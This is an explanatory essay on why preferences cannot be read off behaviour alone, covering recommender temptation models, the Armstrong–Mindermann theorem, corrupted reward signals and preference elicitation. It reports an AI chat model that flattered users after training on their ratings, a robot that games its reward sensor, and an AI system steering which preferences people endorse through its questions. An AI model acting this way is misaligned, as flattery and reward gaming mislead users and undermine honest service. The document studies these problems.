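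In general, the system should weigh what she gains from an item against the chance that she picks it:

expected enrichment = P(picks item) × enrichment of item + P(picks alternative) × average enrichment of alternative

Anwar and colleagues proved that choosing the item with the highest expected enrichment in each round is also best over many rounds, provided the system knows everything except what alternative the person has at the time. They showed that any plan that starts differently can be improved, either by moving a later item to the start or by replacing the first item with a better one. Adding a recommendation can do harm in this model, because the person may choose one very tempting item over everything more enriching.

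A real platform would have to estimate the two utilities, which requires ratings as well as choices. The model assumes that a rating combines enrichment and temptation in the same way as a choice, but with a larger λ. If λ is 0.75 for ratings, the clip's rating score is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75. An engineer who knows both scores and both values of λ can solve two equations to recover the two utilities, 2 and 9.

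Another engineer could swap the labels, calling 9 the clip's enrichment and 2 its temptation. If she also swaps the weights, so that λ is 0.75 for choices and 0.25 for ratings, the clip still has a choice score of 7.25 and a rating score of 3.75. Only the assumption that λ is larger for ratings rules out this swap. Anwar and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. That is plausible, but the user's ratings get priority over her choices because of a further inference, that her more reflective judgments show what she really wants.

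In simulations, their method produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. It also beat recommending by clicks or ratings in a test with real movie ratings from the site MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that the ratings measured pure enrichment. The simulated users behave according to the model's assumptions, so these tests can't show whether real people do.

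The model also leaves out the woman's wish to be rid of the craving, because temptation changes what she picks but never lowers her total.

### Steering a feed by refusing to watch

A user whose feed maximizes engagement can try to change it by ignoring content she wishes she didn't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worth the effort. His model assumes that a deliberate "system 2" determines whether she starts watching, an impulsive "system 1" determines how long she continues, and the platform gains from longer viewing.

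Suppose a clip is worth 4 to her and a documentary 5, but clips keep her watching twice as long. Many other users really do prefer clips, so she gets clips by default. Let γ be how much she values a reward one recommendation from now, compared with the same reward immediately. If she accepts the clips indefinitely, their total value to her is

4 + 4γ + 4γ² + … = 4 / (1 − γ)

If she refuses the first clip, she gets nothing for that step. But people who prefer clips never refuse them, so the platform can now identify her and switch to documentaries. The total value is then

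0 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5γ / (1 − γ)

Refusing is better if 5γ is more than 4, which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. Hers must be longer than 5. The general condition is

horizon > r(documentary) / (r(documentary) − r(clip))

where r is the value to her. If the clip were worth 4.5, she would need a horizon above 10. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead does best, by her own discounted reckoning, to watch the clips.

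A button for showing disinterest would help. She could identify herself without giving up clips entirely, and in the model she watches about half of those she sees. Clips hold her attention twice as long as documentaries, so at that rate they earn the platform no more than documentaries would. If pressing the button takes 0.5 in effort, her first step is worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

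This theoretical result assumes that she knows exactly what each item is worth to her and that the platform correctly anticipates how its users behave. Shirali also assumes that her system 2 pursues her true interests, which settles the priority question in advance. Even then, she has to refuse clips herself, which she finds difficult at midnight.

A platform's efforts to change users' behavior can also affect its later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a temporary campaign meant to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behavior the campaign caused, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended.

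### Flattery and ratings in chat assistants

Ratings can mislead too, although giving a reply a thumbs-up takes a little more reflection than letting another clip play. OpenAI discovered this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

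OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It doesn't estimate the effect of the ratings separately, and it suspects that the model's memory of past conversations also contributed in some cases.

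Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had not tested specifically for sycophancy.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This might help if people tire of flattery. But the diet assistant that Carroll and colleagues imagined was trained on long-term satisfaction, and it learned to soothe the user's worries about her health.

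OpenAI's account shows that users liked replies that the company, on reflection, did not want its model to give. OpenAI does not report surveying users on whether they wanted to be flattered. It overruled their ratings based on its own written guidelines, which discourage sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated sycophantic replies 0.38 points higher for quality and scored 0.51 points higher on wanting to use the assistant again. The replies also made them 1.08 points more convinced that they were in the right in a personal conflict and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. A developer who trained on ratings or return visits would therefore reinforce the replies that had these effects.

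Whether the effects are bad for a participant depends partly on who was at fault, since someone who did nothing wrong may have nothing to repair. The measurements also don't show what participants would think of their own ratings. After learning that a reply was flattery, some might wish they had not enjoyed it, while others might be glad of the support.

### When people are wrong about what they prefer

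The evidence so far gives some reason to trust what people say over what they click or rate, but doing so made predictions worse in one study, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 16 email scenarios with the help of a language model, varying the email's urgency, the effort it took to write, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and picked the one in each pair where they would rather have an AI draft the email. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

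Participants ranked urgency first among four factors, but it had almost no overall relation to their choices. The effort of writing mattered most and had a correlation of 0.60 with how strongly they preferred help. Weighting the factors by participants' rankings predicted 57.7% of the 750 choices, while weighting them by behavior predicted 61.3%. Weighting all four equally predicted 58.9%, slightly more than using the rankings.

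The gap is smaller than it sounds. Urgency and effort were nearly tied in average rank (2.06 and 2.18), and the difference in accuracy comes to about 27 choices out of 750. Urgency may also have effects that cancel out. People seemed to want more help with urgent emails when the emails were routine, although this pattern was not statistically significant. The choices were also about imaginary emails, so they too were a kind of stated preference.

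Still, people explained their choices differently afterwards. Urgency came up in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66% of their later reflections. An engineer who relied on the reflections would build an assistant that offers help with urgent emails, even those that take ten seconds to write.

Unlike the woman, who knows that she watches the videos and disapproves of it, the email writers were wrong about what influenced them. Lai and colleagues did not ask whether the writers wished that urgency influenced them more. Anyone who did could have been reporting a meta-preference accurately by putting urgency first, even though that answer predicted their choices poorly.

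## Why can more observation of behaviour not settle the conflict?

The woman's records cover only a few weeks, but more records would not settle the conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even if an engineer knew what she would do in every situation she could ever face, her behavior would still fit every possible reward function.

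They explain behavior with two components: a reward function R, whose values run from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of a person's good sense, habits and biases. A fully rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while a planner with a weakness for late-night temptation returns policies that go wrong at midnight. If π is the policy that the engineer has observed, the pair (p, R) is compatible with it when

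p(R) = π

Each compatible pair decomposes the policy into R, which specifies the system's goal, and p, which separates the actions that serve that goal from the mistakes.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. So a reward function that values only standing on one leg fits the woman's behavior, if we assume that what she wants has no effect on what she does. Observation puts few limits on the planner either, since any planner that can produce π fits her behavior when paired with the right reward function.

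### Noon and midnight

The planner in that proof is absurd, but more believable planners lead to the same difficulty. Reduce the woman's life to two situations. At noon she can set the lock or leave it off, and at midnight she can watch or sleep. She always sets the lock, and she always dismisses it and watches. At least three decompositions fit:

| Account of her | Rewards at noon | Rewards at midnight | Planner |
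|---|---|---|---|
| She values both acts | Lock +1, no lock −1 | Video +1, sleep −1 | Picks the better option both times |
| She loves sleep | Lock +1, no lock −1 | Video −1, sleep +1 | Picks the better option at noon and the worse one at midnight |
| She loves videos | Lock −1, no lock +1 | Video +1, sleep −1 | Picks the worse option at noon and the better one at midnight |

On the second account, she is weak at midnight, and on the third, she is too strict at noon. All three accounts predict that she will set the lock at noon and watch a video at midnight every day from now on. But they imply different actions for a system meant to help her. It should leave everything as it is if she values both acts, remove the dismiss button if she loves sleep, and delete the lock if she loves videos.

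An engineer could try to weigh the accounts by probability. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy, given a reward function, as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The formula has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any observation. Say the engineer starts out thinking that love of sleep and love of videos are equally likely, and that weakness at midnight is three times as likely as excessive strictness at noon. The sleep account then starts out three times as probable as the video account. Each account gives a probability of 1 to what she does every day, so after ten years of records the sleep account is still exactly three times as probable. The engineer's opinion about planners has decided the matter.

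Watching her in new kinds of situation doesn't help either. In each situation with two options, a reward function can rank them in two ways, and a planner can pick the better or the worse. Two situations therefore allow four rankings and four patterns of error, which make 16 pairs. Her policy fits four of these pairs, one for each ranking. Suppose that in a third situation she leaves her phone in the kitchen at six in the evening. This is good sense on the sleep account and more of her strictness on the video account. There are now 64 pairs, and eight of them fit. With ten situations, 1,024 pairs fit, again one for each ranking. Each observation shows which errors she must be making if a given ranking is hers, but not which ranking is hers.

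Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an even simpler case. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, then keeps pressing another. Perhaps it always wanted the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it always wanted the second, and the switch frees it from something like an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys. All three readings fit, even though Armstrong's readers know the agent's entire program. The same three readings apply to the woman, with the late hour in place of the switch.

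### Half the worst possible regret

The engineer might accept this uncertainty and look for a way to keep the system from going badly wrong despite it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well this can work. They studied agents with unreliable reward signals, such as a house robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the false reading is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking a cake. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating behavior as an unreliable signal of what a person wants.

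The theorem concerns regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best one. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function gives it a regret at least half as large as the highest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

Suppose the system controls the woman's phone for ten nights. Each night it can lock the phone, so that she sleeps, or leave it open, so that she watches videos. If she loves sleep, a night of sleep is worth 1 and a night of videos 0. If she loves videos, the values are reversed. A system that locks the phone on k nights therefore gets a total of k if she loves sleep and 10 − k if she loves videos. Its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible total of 10, is 10 − k if she loves sleep and k if she loves videos. Locking the phone every night risks a regret of 10, the worst possible. Locking it on five nights gives a regret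 of 5 in either case, and any other number of nights risks more.

The general proof pairs every reward function with its mirror image in the same way. Let rewards run from 0 to 1 over t steps, and let the mirror image of R be 1 − R. If a policy collects a total of G under R, it collects t − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect under R. Then:

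regret under R = M − G

regret under the mirror image = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least half of that. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the reward function with the largest gap between M and m, because that gap is the worst regret possible.

This is a worst-case result, so it matters only if the worst case is worth worrying about. Reversing a plausible reward function usually gives an implausible one. For example, we can safely ignore the possibility that commuters want to arrive as late as possible. In the woman's case, however, reversing a reward function that favours sleep gives one that favours videos, and both are plausible.

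Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to define manipulation. They say a system overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret. If the woman loves sleep, the app overrides her reward function by offering the next clip at midnight, but if she loves videos, a phone overrides it by prompting her at noon to set a lock. Someone can therefore apply the definition only after choosing a decomposition.

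### Preferring the simplest explanation

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one, a principle called Occam's razor. In the 2018 reviews for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee argued that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound, and that the important new result was that a preference for simplicity does not help.

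Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. They then construct three compatible pairs that they call degenerate. Applied to the woman, these are:

- She wants nothing. Her reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner returns her usual policy whatever the reward function is.
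- She wants exactly what she does. Her reward function gives 1 to whatever her policy does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She always does what she wants least. Her reward function gives −1 to whatever her policy does and 0 to everything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The second of these is in effect the first row of the earlier table, on which she values both acts.

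The degenerate pairs are simple because each needs only a few more instructions than the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy π, which the extra instructions turn into a degenerate pair. For example, the reward function under which she wants exactly what she does only has to return 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, and its planner only needs a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

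The size of c depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which a sensible decomposition is the single character 0 and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions take at most c bits for some c that seems small. Their proof holds for any such language, and ordinary programming languages appear to qualify. But defining which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave to intuition.

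Even in a reasonable language, the proof shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. Simplicity is usually turned into probability by halving a program's probability for every extra bit. If the sensible pair were the shortest and the conversions added ten bits, the sensible pair would be about a thousand times as probable as a degenerate one. Favouring simpler programs would mislead the engineer in this way only if the sensible pair were longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they call this a conjecture.

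They give three reasons. First, a sensible pair contains a great deal of detail about people's biases. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the strength of the effect in every such case. Second, judgments of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behavior and have not found one.

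The argument from detail is weaker than it looks, because a complete policy includes the same anchoring effects, which show up in what people pay. The policy is therefore complex too, and the conjecture requires the sensible pair to be more complex still. If human brains combine wants with imperfect methods of pursuing them, the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might include both. The failed search is also limited evidence, since people have rarely had anything close to a complete policy to work from.

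The variation in people's judgments is better evidence. If two observers know everything a person does but disagree about which of her actions are mistakes, a program that records one observer's verdict needs information that isn't in the behavior. In the case of noon and midnight, two bits are enough to record what the woman does, and recording which of her choices were mistakes takes two more. However, the same variation makes it less clear that there is a single sensible pair to find.

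Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner p, they define its negative, −p, by (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, then applying −p to −R also gives π, because the two minus signs cancel. Every decomposition therefore has a counterpart with the opposite reward function, and in a reasonable language the two have nearly the same complexity.

The sleep and video accounts are partners of this kind. Reversing every sign in the sleep rewards gives the video rewards. Negating a planner that is right at noon and wrong at midnight gives one that is wrong at noon and right at midnight. The two accounts therefore differ in complexity by at most the length of the instructions for changing some signs. One might be a few bits shorter in a particular language, but that difference would come from the choice of language and would not be evidence about the woman.

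Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalizing slow programs does not exclude the pair in which she wants nothing. It doesn't exclude the other two degenerate pairs either, if the planner can read the program that computes the rewards. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, because every degenerate pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Rohin Shah cautions in a note introducing Armstrong's post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It suggests, but does not prove, that the complexity penalties machine-learning engineers normally use would also fail.

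### Ambiguity that more environments can remove

Researchers knew long before this theorem that many reward functions can fit the same behavior, and they have found ways to narrow the possibilities. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two sources of this ambiguity. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the same policy optimal. The second comes from observing the person in only one environment, and experiments can remove it.

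For example, suppose a friend's message appears after half of the clips the woman watches. She may value a clip at 1 and a message at 0, or a clip at 0 and a message at 2. Either way, watching a clip is worth 1 to her on average, so her behavior is the same. An experimenter can find out which she values by turning the messages off. Watching is then still worth 1 to her if she values clips but 0 if she values messages, so she will behave differently in the two cases.

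Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an extreme case of this ambiguity. Setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often a person takes it always fits her behavior perfectly. But these rewards mix what she enjoys about an action with what she expects to follow from it, so they can mispredict her behavior when an action's consequences change.

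Observing behavior in two environments is sometimes enough to identify the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing behavior under two suitably different sets of consequences, or two different degrees of patience, determines the reward function up to an added constant, if any reward function fits both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that this works exactly when the equations from the two environments leave only that constant undetermined. Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only a small number of experiments to identify the reward function.

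These results all assume that the person acts optimally, or optimally apart from a specific kind of randomness. Without this assumption, the second environment no longer helps. If the woman keeps watching after the messages stop, she may like clips, or she may like messages and keep watching out of habit. Rawat and Rust conclude that inferring rewards requires strong prior assumptions, and that researchers have done relatively little work on people who are not fully rational.

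### Why predictive accuracy cannot score a model of mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes the same difficulty without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem", an engineer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

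Engineers usually choose between models by testing which one better predicts new data. Christiano objects that this test cannot choose between models of a person's mistakes. One team of engineers might model the woman's midnight viewing as the mistake, while another models her noon lock as the mistake. Both models would correctly predict everything she did over a thousand new days. The test would rule out a third model that predicted she would sleep, but it gives no reason to prefer either of the first two.

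The two teams' predictions are equally good, so no further fact about what the woman does can show that one of them has the wrong model. Better psychology would still improve the predictions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any model of how preferences lead to behaviour will in practice be partly wrong, and they study how much error an inferred reward function can tolerate. They also note that true preferences matter less if the purpose is imitation. A system that only had to copy the woman could use either team's model.

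Christiano makes an exception for narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Rawat and Rust mention a similar case, a study of professional tennis players. The study assumes that servers want to win the game, and infers what they believe about their chances of success from the directions of their serves. If servers do want to win, poor choices can count as evidence of mistaken beliefs.

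Driving, tennis and Lunar Lander are all easy because nobody disputes the goal. The woman's choice at midnight is at least as narrow as these tasks, but its goal is in dispute.

### Would a few mild assumptions be enough?

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and their judgments often agree. The theorem would be hard to believe if it meant that nobody could do this. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behavior, which they call normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions* defines one as an assumption that distinguishes between pairs (p, R) that produce the same policy.

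Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that the theorem supports general scepticism about other minds, and considers two possibilities. In the optimistic one, engineers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the software learns from them roughly what a preference is. It can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while racial bias and hindsight bias are quite different from anchoring and from each other. Software might then learn the labeled examples and get everything else wrong. Copying the human ability to interpret other people might not help, because engineers would first have to find that ability among everything else the brain does.

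Armstrong doesn't claim to know which possibility is closer to the truth. But even the optimistic one relies on labels that people agree about, and agreement is hardest to get in the kind of case where the engineer most needs it. Few people would defend anchoring as an expression of what they value, but the woman's two friends would label her midnight viewing differently, and onlookers disagreed about whether the walker at the donut store really preferred the cafe.

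In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one reader suggests that ordinary assumptions would rule out the dangerous reward functions. For example, someone who picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself, is very unlikely to have wanted to stab himself. The reader adds that a person's behavior should be much better than chance at getting what he wants. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but a great many remain, and adding enough examples to exclude them all amounts to writing the right one by hand. The reader answers that the proportion of harmful reward functions must still fall.

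As the reader's examples of sandwiches and knives suggest, a system that assumed people are mostly competent would avoid many disasters, and that may be enough for some purposes. But on both the sleep account and the video account, the woman makes one right choice and one wrong choice, which is exactly chance. Requiring her to do better than chance therefore rules out both accounts and leaves only the one on which she values both acts. If the engineer instead counts every clip she plays as a separate choice, she does better than chance on the video account and worse on the sleep account. The effect of the assumption therefore depends on how the engineer counts choices, even though the assumption sounds neutral.

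Assuming that people learn from experience has a similar effect. For example, the engineer might follow Abdel Sadek and colleagues and assume that the woman's average regret shrinks towards zero. Suppose that she sets the lock at noon and watches at midnight for the rest of her life. On the sleep account, she loses 2 every midnight, the difference between +1 and −1, and on the video account she loses 2 every noon. Her average regret never shrinks on either account, so the assumption excludes both, and the software concludes that she is content with her routine. The assumption is mild for someone trying out films to find out what she likes, but for someone who has struggled with the same habit for years, it rules out the possibility that she is struggling.

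Another reader of Armstrong's post proposes using biology to interpret the agent with the buttons. On this proposal, if flipping the switch reduces the agent's evolutionary fitness, the switch has damaged the agent, which must have wanted the first button. This would settle the question if a loss of fitness reliably indicated a mistake. Christiano thinks reproductive success is the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimizes, but says it is not the answer anyone is looking for. Few people would accept a system that judged the woman's nights by their effect on how many children she has.

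An engineer could also assume that people mean what they say about their own mistakes. But the woman's statements and brain activity are more behaviour to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player whose thoughts would reveal what she wants only to someone who knew how to interpret them.

### What a correct decomposition would leave open

The theorem is about a person with a single reward function. It does not include meta-preferences or require her to have any attitude towards her own wants, so applying it to the woman's conflict takes a further step.

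Suppose the engineer has the correct decomposition. This could mean a correct description of everything the viewer wants, including her enjoyment of the videos, her preference for being rested, her wish not to crave the next clip, and the strength of each. That would completely answer the identification question. But a system still could not use the description alone to decide what to do at midnight, because it does not include a rule for resolving conflicts between her attitudes. The engineer could let the strongest attitude win, or let the viewer's wish about her cravings override them, however strong they are.

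"Correct" could also mean that the decomposition puts the right attitudes in the reward function and the right ones in the planner. Whatever goes into the reward function becomes the system's goal, and whatever goes into the planner counts as a source of error. The friend who would remove the dismiss button puts her craving in the planner, as a weakness that stops her from getting what she wants. The friend who would delete the lock puts her guilt there. The friends agree about how strong the craving and the guilt are, but their decompositions differ. Anyone who calls one of them correct must therefore have already answered the priority question.

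Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of the is–ought problem. The philosopher David Hume argued in the 18th century that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. In their comparison, the person's behavior is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The comparison fits best when the reward function is the goal that a system ought to pursue. If it only describes what she wants, it is another fact about her, although her behavior does not determine it. An engineer who starts from the woman's behavior therefore needs one assumption to infer her preferences and another to decide which of them should count.

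## Would asking the person or examining their brain settle it?

Asking the woman which of her attitudes is a mistake would not settle the question. Her policy includes what she would say in reply to any question, so her statements were already part of the evidence in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. An engineer has to interpret them like the rest of her behavior.

When she tells a friend "I wish I did not want this", she may be reporting a considered judgment, or she may be saying it because the friend disapproves of late nights, or because she is tired that morning and will feel differently by evening. To treat her words as a report of her judgment, the engineer needs a rule about when to trust what people say.

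### A rule for trusting testimony

*Normative assumptions* explains the problem with an example about gifts. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, with equal chances. After getting a sword she says she is happy with it, and after getting an iPhone she says she is unhappy. If she is rational, this tells an engineer two things:

value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after a sword ≥ 0

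value of saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after an iPhone ≤ 0

Neither line includes the value of the sword itself, because she didn't choose the gift. The engineer can't rule out that she prefers iPhones and likes complaining about them. The engineer has to assume that expressions of regret are accurate to infer her view of the gift from her words.

Even that assumption doesn't rule out a person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and bungles the lie. The post suggests also watching whether she tries to get the sword. If her efforts match her words over many trials, the simplest explanation is that she wants the sword and is competent at both getting it and talking about it. This test works when words and actions agree, but the woman's agree only in part. Her lock fits what she says about the videos, but dismissing the lock does not.

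Trust also depends on context. People thank formal relatives for presents they dislike, and one reader of the post points out that someone might regret every choice she makes. An engineer could add an exception for each case. But the post concedes that a rule with complicated exceptions loses the benefit of simplicity, because the exceptions become hard to distinguish from arbitrary ones.

Asking people which of their statements are honest produces more statements that may not be honest. A follow-up post, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers training software on a database of labeled lies and half-truths. The labels would also be human statements, and if other people wrote them, the software would use some people's biases to judge the biases of others.

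Still, regret is partly predictable. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) examines whether phone and smartwatch data can predict, before a social media session starts, whether the person will regret it. The gap between intended and actual use explained regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session did. People also regretted a session more when it displaced something they valued, such as sleep or work. Given one regretted and one unregretted session from the same person, the software ranked the regretted one as riskier about 74% of the time, or 73% without the watch. Its predictions met the usual standard for acceptable accuracy for only about a quarter of users.

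The woman's regret probably follows a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that she is only in a bad mood. But if regret mostly measures departures from a plan, an engineer who minimizes regret has chosen to favor the plan. The woman could also close the gap between her plan and her behavior by planning to stay up until two.

### Questions that change the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 survey study by Schuman and Ludwig as evidence that the order of questions can change how people judge their own values. For example, the woman may hesitate to disown the videos if an app first asks what she enjoys about them, but disown them readily if it first asks how tired she was at work. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers cannot simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality, because it depends partly on her history and on how someone presents the issue.

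This is a bigger problem when the questioner has something to gain. *Learning (meta-)preferences* warns that an AI system can influence which meta-preferences people endorse by choosing what to ask. The post suggests relying on data the system can no longer affect, such as the past year's behavior. But the woman may have said little about her cravings last year, and asking her now what she would have said then lets the system influence her answer again.

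Armstrong's remedy is to limit the questions. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines a hypothetical as a short prompt, such as a friend's question or something on television, that makes a person imagine and judge a situation. She doesn't have to answer aloud. The prompt must also be the first of its kind within a short period, perhaps a week, so that a series of questions cannot lead her to a new opinion.

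Nobody could put every such prompt to one person, so the system would estimate her reactions instead. One reader worried that someone asked whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights might answer at random, then defend that answer later to stay consistent. Estimating her reaction avoids this problem because she never gives an answer that she might feel bound to defend.

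Short prompts can still produce contradictions. The woman might say yes to "Would you like to be free of the craving?" and no to "Would you like a program to change what you want?", even if the same program would do both. Armstrong expects contradictions like this and thinks their pattern contains information. In this case, it might show that she dislikes the craving but dislikes tampering more. Or she might just be reacting to the wording, in which case the engineer can't work out which wording to use just by keeping the prompts short.

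A short question can also set off a long chain of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* describes a case in which the fire at Notre-Dame threatens a relic, and ten firefighters could save it with a 10% chance that all ten die. Someone could quickly answer that no object is worth a human life. Someone reasoning more slowly could treat the risk as equal to one certain death, allow for status quo bias, consider that firefighters accept danger as part of their job, and estimate what the relic is worth to millions of people. The slower answer combines many preferences and meta-preferences. The post classifies the reasoning as a meta-preference too, because it determines what to consider and what to ignore. If someone asked the woman whether her phone should lock her out at midnight, she would probably reason in the same mixed way, and the engineer would learn her answer but not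 which preferences and meta-preferences produced it.

First reactions may not deserve so much trust. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats the preferences a person ends up with as decisive. Its condition of "reflective endorsement" allows a system to influence someone only if she still supports the whole course of events when she looks back on it at a chosen time. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on that time, and that a designer must also specify how to find out what she thinks. The diet assistant that soothed its user's worries could meet this condition, since she ended up satisfied. One-step hypotheticals would expose the problem with that assistant, because they rely on people's views from before the system has changed them, but they also leave out anything people learn later. Choosing when to ask therefore favors some of a person's attitudes over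 others.

### Two programs that make the same move

The theorem is about behavior, so evidence about the process that produces the behavior might get around it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this in an appendix with a hand of poker.

Alice and Bob each hold two cards and share five more on the table. Alice has two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. This gives her a full house, which Bob can beat only with the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold. He has been playing very confidently, though. Alice could fold and let Bob win, but she calls, so the better hand wins.

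She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility:

| Alice's goal | How she estimates her chance of winning | When she calls | This hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | From the cards | Chance above 50% | High estimate, so she calls |
| Bob | From Bob's behavior | Chance below 50% | Low estimate, so she calls |

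In this hand, Alice makes the same move under either of two exactly opposite rewards, so an observer can tell what she wants by reading the program but not from the move alone.

Normally we would find out what Alice wants by watching her in other situations, for example when she catches a glimpse of Bob's cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that this relies on assumptions people already share about each other. An Alice who wants Bob could in principle run a different program from a money-loving Alice and still behave exactly like her in every situation, although she would not resemble any human we know.

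### What a signal stands for

Alice's program is easy to read because its parts have helpful names, such as "card estimate", whereas the parts of a brain don't come labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann note that reading a program by its names works only if the parts do what their names suggest.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* explores this difficulty with a program that mixes the two estimates:

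P(win) = a × estimate from cards + (1 − a) × estimate from Bob's behavior

Alice calls if the result is above 0.5. The estimate from cards rises with the quality of her hand, so its meaning is fairly clear. The other estimate is harder to interpret. Suppose that a is 0, and that this number falls when Bob looks confident, so Alice folds. Her apparent goal depends on what a low number means. If it means that she expects to lose, she is folding to save her money. But if she thinks a confident Bob is bluffing, a low number means that she expects to win, and she is folding to let him have the pot.

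The post suggests some evidence that would help. If the number estimates her chance of winning, it should rise with better cards and adjust in the right direction when Bob reveals his hand. Its connections to other parts of the program also matter. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to "dolphin", but she picks "New York", a city on the coast. Her model of his word associations is wrong and gets worse every time she updates it. If it belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him, she is more likely trying to understand him and failing, even though the word-association model on its own might look like a tool for losing on purpose.

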